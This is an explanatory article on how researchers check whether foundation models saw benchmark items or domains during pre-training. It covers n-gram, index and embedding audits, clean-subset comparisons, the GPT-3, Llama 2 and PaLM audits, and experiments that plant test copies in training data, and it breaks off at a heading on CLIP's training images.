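# Checking whether foundation models saw a test domain in pre-training, and what this shows about transfer and leakage

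## What it means for a model to have seen a test domain, and how this is checked

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on a very broad collection of data and then adapt to many uses. Examples include the language models behind chatbots and models for images, tables, time series and DNA. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and the data used in it are called the pre-training corpus. For a language model, the corpus is typically an enormous quantity of web pages, books and code. For an image model, it may be hundreds of millions of online pictures with their captions. In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, demonstrations or rewards. This stage uses far less data, but that data can also contain test material.

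Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. The practice began when researchers split one dataset into a training part and a test part, so they knew the model had not trained on the test. With a corpus scraped from the web, nobody knows in advance whether it contains the test. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a search engine for training corpora, describes how test items end up in web text. Some benchmark makers had taken their questions from the web. Other questions were reused in later quizzes, were quoted as examples in papers and blogs, or happened to match something already online.

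A model may score high on a test because it learned something that carries over to new material, or because its training data included the test itself or a lot of similar material.

### Items, domains and tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pencil sketches of birds from a museum's collection, and a model must pick the correct species for each sketch from two names. An image model pre-trained on captioned web pictures scores 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Had the model "seen" the test during pre-training?

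The model may have seen the test sketches themselves. Item exposure means that a test item, or a near copy such as a crop or a rescan, was in the training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Let b(x, x′) be 1 if two items count as the same and 0 otherwise. A model has seen item x if its training data contain at least one x′ with b(x, x′) = 1. This definition is exact, but it doesn't settle which items count as the same, such as a sketch and its mirror image, or two drawings of the same stuffed heron by the same artist. The same problem arises in text with semantic duplicates, which are training examples that have the same content as a test item in different words or code. The paper also calls a dataset partially seen if the model has seen one of its items and fully seen if it has seen them all, so "the test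 was in the training data" can mean that the model saw one test sketch or all of them.

Domain exposure means that the corpus contained other material of the same kind, such as bird drawings from field guides or art students' homework, but none of the museum's sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) distinguish "sample contamination" from "domain contamination" for images. They point out that deleting every copy of a test picture leaves all the other pictures in its style in the corpus.

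Task exposure means that a model has trained on questions in the same form as the test's. For example, a model trained on thousands of photographs with the prompt "which of these two species is this?" has practised the test's format without seeing any sketches. The idea comes from *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023), which compared how language models did on datasets released before and after their training data was collected. The models did surprisingly better on the older datasets, even when the comparison controlled for difficulty. On classification tasks where task exposure was impossible, they rarely showed a statistically significant improvement over always giving the most common answer. Release dates alone cannot separate the kinds of exposure, because if a dataset is old enough for its format to have spread, its items may also have leaked. Li and Flanigan therefore also used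 other checks, including direct inspection of training data.

### Searching the training data

An exposure audit is a search of training data, or of its documentation, for a test's items or domain. Most audits require the data itself, which seriously limits who can do them. In October 2024, Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard and found that none of the developers had disclosed the training corpus. The methods below are therefore mostly for developers examining their own models and outsiders studying the minority of models with open data.

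Researchers usually audit text corpora by searching for copied n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the word pieces that language models process). A twenty-word sentence, for example, contains eight 13-grams. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training dataset of that name, describes a typical procedure. The researchers convert the benchmark text to one Unicode form and lower case, split it into tokens and drop very common words. They cut the rest into 13-grams and discard those that match patterns for boilerplate such as exam instructions. Next they remove every 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's own training split, which leaves only text specific to the test. Then they scan the corpus for the remaining 13-grams.

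Such a scan flags too much when benchmarks share stock phrases. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) cite "to make every square inch of the", from a set of school mathematics problems, as the sort of template that distorts overlap scores. Missed items are probably the bigger problem. Changing one word in ten destroys every 13-gram in a passage while leaving the question intact. Singh and colleagues found that on nearly all of their 13 benchmarks, values of n above 8 missed items on which models had gained. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, moving from 10-grams to 8-grams raised the share of items with some overlap from 33.8% to 67.9%. But shorter n-grams can match too much text to be useful. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's team used 8-grams and found that on some tests, including MMLU-Pro, so much text matched that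 they could not estimate any effect on the score.

The n-gram scan makes a list from the test and checks the corpus against it. With an index, engineers process the corpus once, and anyone can then look up any phrase in seconds. The classic index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows that position. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, and a program finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches. A suffix array can take six times the space of the text. Xu and colleagues use a compressed relative, the FM-index, which keeps only every 32nd entry of the array and a reversibly shuffled, compressed copy of the text. The program rebuilds the other entries from that copy when it needs them. Their indexes are 44% of the size of the corpus, and they indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine.

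To audit a benchmark, they cut each question into stretches of 50 characters, starting a new stretch at every word, and compute

η = (stretches that occur at least once in the corpus) ÷ (all stretches in the question).

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. A language model then sorted the dirty questions by the text around them. In one large filtered web corpus, 82.6% appeared with their answers exactly as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. In a raw web crawl from early 2025, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. The share of dirty questions therefore overstates exposure to the answers, by an amount that varies with the corpus. Only 1% to 3% were false matches, which came from very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", found in an unrelated dialogue. The search can also miss copies with small differences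 in the text, because it requires an exact match, including capitalization.

Neither method detects a reworded question, and for a sketch both can search only the caption. In these cases researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts or images so that similar inputs get similar lists. The auditor embeds the test items and the corpus, measures the cosine similarity of each pair (1 if the two lists point in the same direction, around 0 if they are unrelated) and retrieves each test item's nearest neighbours. These are ranked by similarity, with no natural cut-off. For a sketched heron, the neighbours might include the same sketch, another artist's heron, a stork and a photograph of a heron in the same pose.

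A person or a second model has to judge whether the neighbours found by an embedding search are duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched training data of the open model Olmo 3 this way, and only 60% to 85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were semantic duplicates. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates, which suggests how much n-gram audits can miss. The embedding search also misses duplicates that rank below the cutoff, and the judge makes mistakes.

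*IronLLM* (2026), a paper on compact language models for robots and similar devices, checked the pre-training corpus with a weighted 5-gram index and the post-training instructions with embeddings. It counted an example as contaminated only if the example matched a benchmark item in both its meaning and what it asked for, and it excluded related examples that were written independently. This rule is sensible for checking whether a model saw particular test items, but a check for whether it saw the domain should also count those related examples.

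Exposure to the sketch domain is measured by how many sketches the corpus contains, whether or not any of them closely matches a test image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues made a similar measurement for a corpus of 200 million captioned web images by training classifiers to label each image. They first wrote a rule based on texture. Images that keep fine-grained texture are natural, images with flat or simplified texture are renditions (sketches, paintings, graphics), and collages, pictures of text and borderline cases are ambiguous. They labelled 19,000 random images from the corpus by hand, along with 12,000 from existing test sets, and trained the classifiers on 13,000 of the corpus images. Then they set the confidence threshold so that 98% of the validation images placed in a class belonged there.

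That 98% is the classifier's precision. Its recall, the share of all the natural images that it found, was only about 41% on the validation images. Renditions made up 7.9% of the corpus at the strict threshold and 13.9% at the default threshold, where more of the labels are wrong. The 7.9% figure is best read as a lower bound. Which error matters more depends on how the labels are used. Building a sketch-free corpus by keeping only images confidently labelled as photographs loses many good photographs and little else, but deleting only those confidently labelled as sketches leaves many sketches in.

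The easiest audit is to read the documentation and trace the training datasets by name and source, looking for the museum, its website, or a collection that includes its drawings. This may be all an outsider can do, and it is weak evidence both for and against the model having seen the drawings. A listed dataset may have lost the relevant part before training began. Fu and colleagues note that developers usually deduplicate, filter and mask the datasets they list, so models train on slightly different versions of them. The drawings can also be in the training data without being named in the documentation, since a general web crawl picks up copies on blogs and quiz sites, under any title or none.

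### Leakage, domain familiarity and transfer

An audit counts matches. How many points of the score depend on those matches is a separate matter, and the direct way to find out is to train the model again on a different corpus. Write A(D) for the accuracy on the test after training on corpus D. Suppose, with invented figures, that the museum's test gives these results:

| Training corpus | Accuracy on the bird sketches |
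|---|---|
| Full corpus | 80% |
| Test sketches and their near copies taken out | 77% |
| All sketches taken out | 60% |
| Baseline: guessing between two names | 50% |

Leakage is the part of the score that vanishes when the test items and their near copies stay out of training:

A(full) − A(without items) = 80 − 77 = 3 points.

Domain familiarity is the further part that vanishes when all other material from the domain stays out as well:

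A(without items) − A(without domain) = 77 − 60 = 17 points.

Transfer is what remains above a stated baseline when the model never saw the domain:

A(without domain) − baseline = 60 − 50 = 10 points.

The three add up to the 30 points by which the model beats guessing, but the split is less exact than it looks. The transfer figure depends on the baseline. If the museum already had an older program that scored 55%, the same model would show 5 points of transfer over it. Task exposure is not measured separately. If the corpus contained two-choice questions about bird photographs, they were there in every run, and their contribution is included in the 10 points of transfer. The order in which data is added or removed also matters, because a few leaked sketches may help a model little if it has millions of other sketches to learn from, and much more if it has none. Finally, 3 points is a small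 difference on 1,000 items, where a score near 80% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, not counting the slight differences between models trained on identical data.

Researchers who remove data from a training set also have to add back an equal amount, because less data usually means a worse model. Otherwise, a drop in performance after deleting 16 million sketches could come from losing the sketches or from having 16 million fewer images. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a retraining run that keeps the amount of data constant. The researchers started with 630 million rows of web text and removed every row that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark, 0.13% of the total. They then applied their selection rule to the remaining rows until they again had 126 million, and trained a model of 1.34 billion parameters from scratch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues likewise compared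 each photographs-only corpus with a random sample of the same size. The choice of replacement data still has some effect on the result. If photographs of birds replace the sketches, the model gets extra practice with birds, and the measured drop shrinks.

The word "domain" needs a stated boundary for the same reason. Removing only pencil sketches of birds, while leaving in sketches of horses and engravings of birds, might lower accuracy to 70% instead of 60%. Transfer would then be 20 points instead of 10, with the same model and the same test. Both figures are correct, but they measure transfer to differently defined domains, and a reader who is told only that "the domain" was missing cannot tell which definition was used.

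*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of leakage by training pairs of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair got a standard English corpus, after documents matching the test items had been removed. The other got the same corpus with some test items inserted at random, each 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, while other items were left out as a control. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of an item was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests. Accuracy on the control items rose little or not at all, and on one test, WinoGrande, it fell. So these models mostly memorised particular items and learned little about the test in general.

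*Hubble* also shows why exposure should be distinguished from leakage. When the researchers inserted the test material only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. For a given number of copies, memorisation was also weaker when the training corpus was larger. An audit of the data would still have flagged the material in both cases. The experiment does not measure domain familiarity, because the researchers did not remove the rest of the domain from the corpus.

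### The clean-subset shortcut

Pre-training is expensive, so very few people can repeat it to settle a dispute about a benchmark. Researchers commonly keep the same model and divide the test instead. They flag items the model may have seen in pre-training, treat the rest as the clean subset, and compare the model's scores on the whole test and the clean subset. Singh and colleagues call the whole-test score minus the clean-subset score the "estimated performance gain".

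Suppose an audit of a second invented model flags 400 of the 1,000 bird sketches. The model gets 360 of those right (90%) and 420 of the 600 clean ones (70%), so it scores 780 out of 1,000, or 78%, overall. The estimated gain is 78 − 70 = 8 points, but this doesn't establish that exposure added 8 points to the score.

That follows only if the flagged sketches were about as hard as the clean ones, and they may well not be. Pictures that get copied around the web tend to show robins and swans, and a model can recognise a swan without having seen that particular drawing. If the same model, retrained without the 400 flagged sketches, would still get 85% of them right, its overall score would be (340 + 420) ÷ 1,000 = 76%, and the true leakage would be 2 points, not the 8 that the clean-subset comparison gives. If the flagged sketches were instead obscure warblers on which the retrained model would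 do no better than guessing, its overall score would fall to 62%, and the true leakage would be 16 points, while the comparison would still give 8.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured the size of this error using the *Hubble* pairs, where the uncontaminated twin provides the correct score. They repeatedly drew 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, with 30% of them heavily duplicated in training. When the duplicated questions were easy, the uncorrected score was off by only 0.5 points, since the model would have got most of them right anyway. Giving less weight to questions that looked memorised, a softer version of the clean-subset idea, increased the error to 7.5 points. When the duplicated questions were hard, the uncorrected score was off by 29.2 points, and down-weighting reduced the error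 only to 22.3. Estimating how the model would have answered the memorised questions without having seen them did better on these hard questions, but the error was still large, at about 10 to 15 points.

The proposed remedy, "spiking", is for developers to deliberately insert some test items into the training data at known rates, then use them to calibrate a detector of memorised items. Ten such items were enough to calibrate a simple detector, but the method requires the developer's cooperation, and the simulation covered only exact copies.

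A clean-subset comparison can also show virtually no effect, as it did for Llama 3 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Meta's team flagged an estimated 52% of the set as overlapping with the training data. The matches may have been superficial, or the models may have been able to answer those questions anyway, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether domain familiarity should count

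Suppose everyone accepts the figures of 3, 17 and 10 points for the first model. Hardly anyone defends the 3 points, but more people defend the 17.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as leaked information that gives a signal about the right answer to at least one test item. This excludes practice on related data and test inputs without their answers, such as one of the museum's sketches with no species name attached. They argue that meeting similar data in pre-training is no different in kind from fine-tuning on a task's training set, which nobody objects to. Singh and colleagues add that a model that beats guessing must have got its ability from its corpus. For example, it can answer factual questions only if the corpus contained the facts.

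The distinction between seeing test items and seeing only their domain may matter less than one might expect. Palavalli and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an early language model, extra pre-training on either a benchmark's test items or an equal number of other items from the same source, then fine-tuned it as usual. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the model without extra pre-training scored 27.2 on a measure of word overlap with the reference summary. Test items raised this to 29.84, and other items from the same source raised it to 29.81. In question answering, however, the test items tended to help more. GPT-2 is also small, and larger models memorise more readily, so the two scores may not be as close for them.

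Mayilvahanan and colleagues exclude the 17 points because researchers built sketch benchmarks to test whether a model trained on photographs could recognise the same objects in a style it had never met. If the corpus holds millions of sketches, a high score no longer shows this, even if every copy of a test image has been removed. They found that the image model CLIP did far worse on renditions when retrained without them, and called its apparent generalisation an illusion. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a related doubt about text and code. In their experiments, training on duplicates of some benchmark items often improved scores on the benchmark's other items but mostly did nothing for related benchmarks, a pattern they call "shallow generalization". By analogy, some of the 17 points might reflect skill with one tradition of pencil drawing, and a test on sketches from a different museum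 would help show how much.

The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. Palavalli and colleagues concede that prior practice on a task may undercut a claim of "zero-shot" performance, meaning success without any training examples of that task. Whether a score is inflated depends on the claim it is used to support. A company that sells an app for naming birds in people's drawings can fairly advertise 77%, since its customers do not care where the skill came from and their drawings will resemble the ones on the web. Researchers who claim that the model learned birds from photographs and recognises them in a medium it never saw can report only 60%, which is 10 points above the 50% expected by chance.

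## Word-overlap audits of language models, from GPT-3 onward

### The GPT-3 audit

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and described how the team had searched its training data for the tests they scored it on. An earlier team had already found and deleted a training document that overlapped with its test, and OpenAI's check of GPT-2, the previous model, had found overlaps that often came to only a few percent of a test. But GPT-3's training data was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2's, and much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

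The GPT-3 team first tried to remove test material from the training data. A program looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test and the training data, ignoring case and punctuation. It deleted each run and a window of 200 characters around it, which split the document. It then discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters and any document split into more than ten pieces. It kept runs that appeared in more than ten training documents, because most of them were legal boilerplate or well-known phrases. This exemption could also leave in a test question that a dozen quiz sites had copied.

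The program had a bug and failed on long documents such as books. By the time the team found out, GPT-3 was already trained and retraining it would have cost too much. So they searched again, this time to flag test items for a clean-subset comparison. They flagged an item if it shared even one run of words with the searched text. The run length now depended on the length of a test's items, and ranged from 8 to 13 words for ordinary tests. The search covered all of the filtered web crawl, but GPT-3 had trained on only about 40% of those documents, so some matches may be with text it never trained on.

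On a quarter of the tests, the search flagged more than half of the items. Four tests built from Wikipedia and one from children's books were almost entirely in the corpus, and the team dropped them from the paper. On most of the others the clean subset gave nearly the same score as the whole test. These are the results for PIQA, for Winograd (puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to) and for three reading tests:

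| Test | Items flagged | Clean items left | Score, whole test | Score, clean subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 29% | 1,312 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Winograd | 60% | 109 | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| DROP (reading) | 93% | 638 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| SQuAD 2 (reading) | 94% | 737 | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| QuAC (reading) | 99% | 38 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

The reading scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. The paper's main text reports that 45% of Winograd was flagged, but its table lists 60%.

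PIQA's creators published the test after OpenAI had collected GPT-3's training data, and they kept the answers hidden. But the question writers had worked from web pages, some of which were in that data. GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the questions flagged for overlap, over ten points higher than on the clean ones, a gap too large to be chance. A model 25 times smaller, with less room to memorise, showed a similar drop on the clean subset. The OpenAI team took this as a sign that the copied questions were simply easier, but said they couldn't prove it and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

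The Winograd result is also marked with an asterisk. The training corpus contained 132 of the puzzles, in a different format from the one given to the model. The 2.4-point drop means little by itself, because a score on 109 items has a sampling error of about 3 points.

The reading tests have the highest flagged shares and probably the least leakage. In these tests, the model answers questions about a passage it is given. Test makers usually take the passages from the web, often from Wikipedia, so a web corpus is very likely to contain them. Suppose a passage reports a football match, and the question asks how much longer the first goal kick was than the second. The web report gives both distances, but so does the passage in the test, and neither gives the difference, which is the answer. In every overlap that the team inspected for these three tests, the corpus contained the passage but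 not the questions and answers.

The DROP score was still 7 points lower on the clean subset. The team's explanation was that the few passages with no match in a huge web corpus differ slightly in kind from the rest. That seems right, and it would also explain why the QuAC score was 10 points higher on its clean subset, which had only 38 items.

Other matches were also misleading. On a test of reversing words, the search mostly flagged palindromes such as "kayak", and removing them lowered the score because the remaining words were harder. On a German-to-English translation test, the search flagged 25% of the items, and the clean subset scored about 2 points lower on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. But every match was in one language only, without a translation, and most were snippets of news. By contrast, much of LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last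 word of a passage, really was in the corpus, but removing the matches hardly changed the score.

Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was relatively insensitive to contamination. They conceded that memorisation could raise a test's score and go unnoticed if the test's clean examples were easier, but they thought this was unlikely to have happened on so many tests at once.

### How the matching rule changes the result

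Later developers kept the clean-subset comparison but defined a match differently. Google's team for PaLM, a 2022 language model, flagged an item only if the corpus contained at least 70% of its 8-grams. OpenAI's GPT-4 team searched the training data for three random 50-character stretches from each item. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's team counted a token as contaminated if it belonged to a run of more than 10 tokens that also occurred in the training data, with up to four mismatches allowed. They classed an item as clean if under 20% of its tokens were contaminated and dirty if over 80% were.

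The rules used for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2 can classify the same overlap differently. For example, a 60-word question might open with a 15-word quotation from a news story in the corpus and have no other overlap with the corpus. GPT-3's rule flags the question because it shares a run of 13 words with the corpus. PaLM's rule doesn't, because only 8 of the question's 53 8-grams (15%) match. Under Llama 2's rule, the question is 25% contaminated (counting words as tokens), which makes it neither "clean" nor "dirty".

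The Llama 2 team also set a stricter standard for saying that leakage had affected a score. They sorted the items of each test into four overlapping groups: clean, not clean, dirty and not dirty. For each group they computed

Z = (group's average score − expected average for a random group of that size) ÷ standard deviation of that average.

If test items leaked, the model should score lower on the clean items than on the rest, and higher on the dirty items. The team counted a test as affected only if Z was above 2 or below −2 for all four groups. They also repeated the search with minimum run lengths of up to 50 tokens, because short matches from many documents can together cover a whole question that no single document contains.

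Only HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of a short text, and the humanities part of MMLU met this standard, and the humanities part had a small effect on MMLU as a whole. On HellaSwag, the largest Llama 2 model scored 92.2% on the dirty items, 80.0% on the clean ones and about 82.5% overall. GPT-3's audit had flagged only 2% of the same 10,042 items and found a change of 0.1 points. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta estimated a gain of up to 14 points on HellaSwag for Llama 3, whose audit used 8-grams with a separate threshold for each test. These models had different training data, so the matching rule can't explain all of the difference between their results.

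A gap between dirty and clean items can also have causes other than leakage. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better training corpora, applied Llama 2's cut-offs to its own data and found no clear relation between a test's flagged share and the change in its score. HellaSwag appeared to be an exception, but removing its flagged examples from the training data did not lower performance.

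Singh and colleagues compared three existing rules with a new one on the same models and corpora. The new rule takes only the longest shared run and divides its length by the length of the item, which gives 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25 for the invented question above. This avoids adding up short matches from unrelated documents. With the new rule, they found a significant gain for 54 of the 91 pairs of model and test, compared with 33 to 37 for the older rules. The older rules showed no gain for any model on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming tasks, so an auditor using one of them would have reported that these tests were unaffected. The new rule showed gains for some models on all three.

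The threshold matters as much as the rule. The best value for the longest-run rule was about 0.08 on MMLU and about 0.2 on competition mathematics, where harmless fragments of word problems often match. A very low threshold flags unaffected items because of such fragments, while a high one leaves affected items in the "clean" group. Both errors push the estimated gain towards zero, and Singh and colleagues argue that this is why earlier developers had found so little. Using the best rule and threshold for each case, they estimated that the largest Llama 1 model had gained about 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

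These estimates may well be too high, because for each model and test the researchers chose the threshold that gave the largest gain relative to its standard error. Choosing this way favours large gains, and a rule that happened to pick out easy questions would also do well. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that only retraining could settle it. None of these rules can find semantic duplicates.

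### Translations in PaLM's training data

The GPT-3 audit found no translations of the German test sentences, but the corpus could still have contained millions of other German sentences alongside their English translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), an early domain-level audit, looked for such material in the training data of the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM. PaLM could translate surprisingly well, even though nobody had deliberately added translations to its multilingual corpus of 780 billion tokens.

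The researchers split the corpus into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each a whole document or part of one. A program labelled the language of every token, and they counted a piece as bilingual if it had a continuous stretch of English and another in one of 44 other languages. By this measure, 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual. They then read 100 English–French examples. Only 20 contained translations, and another 20 had related content in both languages, such as a discussion of a foreign book. Most of the rest contained foreign names and references, unrelated text on the same web page, or people switching languages in conversation.

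To find the translations automatically, they embedded each sentence with a multilingual network. Within each bilingual piece, they matched every sentence in the less common language to its nearest neighbour in the other and kept the pairs that were close enough. They found over 30 million translated pairs, spread over 0.34% of the pieces, with at least thousands of pairs for every language. These are minimum figures, because they searched only for pairs with English and couldn't find translated phrases shorter than a sentence.

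To check that the pairs were real translations, the team trained an ordinary French-to-English translation system on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. The corpus also contained the test's format, so PaLM was exposed to the task as well as the domain. Researchers usually prompt a language model for a translation by writing the name of each language followed by a colon, and this was one of the most common layouts for translations in PaLM's data.

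Retraining PaLM would have been far too expensive, so the researchers trained smaller versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, keeping the amount of data constant. First they replaced the examples that contained translations, which were 0.5% of the total, with other bilingual text. Then they replaced all bilingual text with monolingual foreign-language text, and finally all foreign-language text with English. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no example translations in the prompt.

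| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations from the training data lowered the smaller model's score by 59% and the larger model's by less than 8%. With five example translations in the prompt, the scores fell by 5.9 and 3.0 points, respectively. The larger model could apparently learn much of what it needed from separate texts in the two languages. Even the "English only" version could translate a little, but only from languages in the Latin alphabet. The language detector had probably let some foreign text through, and these languages also resemble English more.

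With only two model sizes, this trend is weak evidence that PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, hardly depended on the translations. Both models also trained on the same amount of data, which probably left the larger one undertrained. The drops combine the effects of domain familiarity and any leakage, since removing all the translations would also have removed any copies of the test's own translations. The detectors also missed some translations, so the models "without translations" still trained on a few.

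### How many copies it takes to raise a score

In the *Hubble* experiments, a single planted copy raised accuracy on some tests. Bordt and colleagues also planted copies, and varied their number, the size of the model and the amount of training. They used questions from seven multiple-choice tests and first removed near-duplicates, because all seven tests contained questions that revealed the answers to others. They then mixed the remaining questions, kept 10,000 out of training, and inserted others between 4 and 144 times.

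The researchers measured training length against a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, named after the Chinchilla model. At that length, a model with 124 million parameters scored 42% on unseen questions, 48% on questions it had seen 4 times, and 96% on those it had seen 144 times. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 52%, 68% and 95%. The researchers did not test questions seen only once in these runs, because in trials the effect was often only one or two points, within the margin of error.

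These figures weaken the GPT-3 team's argument about PIQA. Their smaller comparison model had about 7 billion parameters and had trained for roughly twice the Chinchilla length. If a model with 1.6 billion parameters can gain 16 points from four copies, one with 7 billion can probably memorise test questions too. The similar drop in the two GPT-3 models could therefore mean that the flagged questions were easier, or that both models had memorised some of them.

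Further training on new text reduces the effect of planted test questions. For the smallest model, 12 copies of a question raised scores by 18 points when training ran for twice the Chinchilla length, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla length. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early, between one and two Chinchilla lengths. By seven Chinchilla lengths, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. The later text has to be new to remove the effect completely, because when the researchers instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the model's advantage on the planted questions shrank but levelled off above zero.

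They also tried this on OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, by adding four tests to its training data, four times each, partway through training. Scores rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

Part of the reason is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. What the model learned at step s shrinks by step t to a fraction

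w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜλ),

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the decay setting. With a constant γ of 0.0003 and λ of 0.1, for example, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. The researchers therefore used it to estimate that Llama 3's largest model had forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. For models of that size this is an extrapolation, and it says nothing about test items that arrive near the end of training. Items spread evenly over the whole of training were the ones that models remembered best, and copies scattered around the web would probably be spread in much this way.

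To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead studied MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, in which the model has to write out its answer. They put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test in the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. They trained one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, using the Chinchilla-optimal number of training tokens for its size.

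Planting up to 10 copies of the test in the training data made almost no difference to the share of correct answers. At around 100 copies the scores rose sharply, and with the most copies they reached the ceiling. For the largest model, 100 copies would be about 2% of all its training text, far more than a test is likely to get by accident. But a single copy already improved a finer measure, the probability the model assigns to the correct solution, so a leak can change a model well before it changes the score. For almost all the models with planted copies, this probability was better than the study's estimate of what unlimited training on clean data could achieve, though that estimate is rough because it extends a curve fitted to five small models.

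None of this was mathematical skill, since the largest model solved at most 0.04% of the problems once the researchers reworded them or changed the numbers, however many copies were in its training data. But the version trained without copies did no better. These models couldn't do the mathematics at all, so the experiment can't show how leaked problems affect a model that can.

Training for up to 16 times as long on new text improved the model's predictions of the test solutions if it had seen few copies of them, but made the predictions worse if it had seen many, as the planted text became a smaller share of the total. Fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems ought to help, but it too helped only models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and hurt those that had seen more. The researchers suspect that the heavily exposed models forgot memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve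 problems. A drop in the test score after fine-tuning could therefore be a sign of earlier leakage, though it could have many other causes.

Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, made the largest difference. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At 1, they fell by a factor of up to 40 for models that had seen 1,000 copies, but only by a factor of about 2 for models that had seen 10 or fewer. They fell most on long solutions, because a model reproducing a memorised text can pick a wrong token at any step. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it completes 100 tokens 37% of the time and 400 tokens 2% of the time.

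In practice each further token gets easier, because the model has more of the memorised text to go on. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the average loss at token t (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token) as

loss at t ≈ E + A·t^(−α).

The risks at each token combine to give the chance of completing the whole solution. If E is above zero, every token carries a minimum risk and the chance shrinks exponentially with length, as in the 99% example. If E is about zero and α is at most 1, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If α is above 1, the risk falls so fast that even an endless solution has some chance of staying intact. A higher temperature lowers α, roughly to α divided by the temperature. The researchers call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason. Using it to test for leakage requires care, because random choices also introduce errors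 into genuine solutions, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for models thousands of times larger.

### What a match says about a score

Since 2024 researchers have collected audit results in a public database. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) summarised its first 566 entries, covering 91 datasets and 42 corpora or models, in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*. The database counts a dataset as contaminated if more than 0% of it is affected. Some entries come from searches of training data and others only from a model's outputs, which are often the only evidence outsiders have when developers don't disclose their data. Sainz and colleagues warn that the different kinds of evidence are hardly comparable and advise users to check the method behind each entry.

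GPT-3 has 24 contaminated test sets listed, the most of any model, compared with 3 for Llama 2. This is most likely because OpenAI published overlap figures for every test, including those with only a few matches. A developer that published nothing would have a shorter list. GPT-3's list includes the word-reversal test, which contains palindromes, as well as DROP and QuAC, although the matches that the team inspected for those two contained no questions or answers.

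An auditor therefore can't tell from a match alone whether a score is too high or too low. On RACE-m, another reading test, GPT-3 got 53.0% of the flagged questions right and 60.4% of the clean ones, but this doesn't show that seeing the test made it worse. To estimate how a match affected the score, an auditor has to check whether the matching document contains the answer. The auditor also needs to know how many copies there were, how late in training the model saw them, and whether the test is multiple-choice or asks for a written solution. Even then, the experiments with planted copies give only a rough estimate of the effect.

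## Sketches and paintings in CLIP's training images

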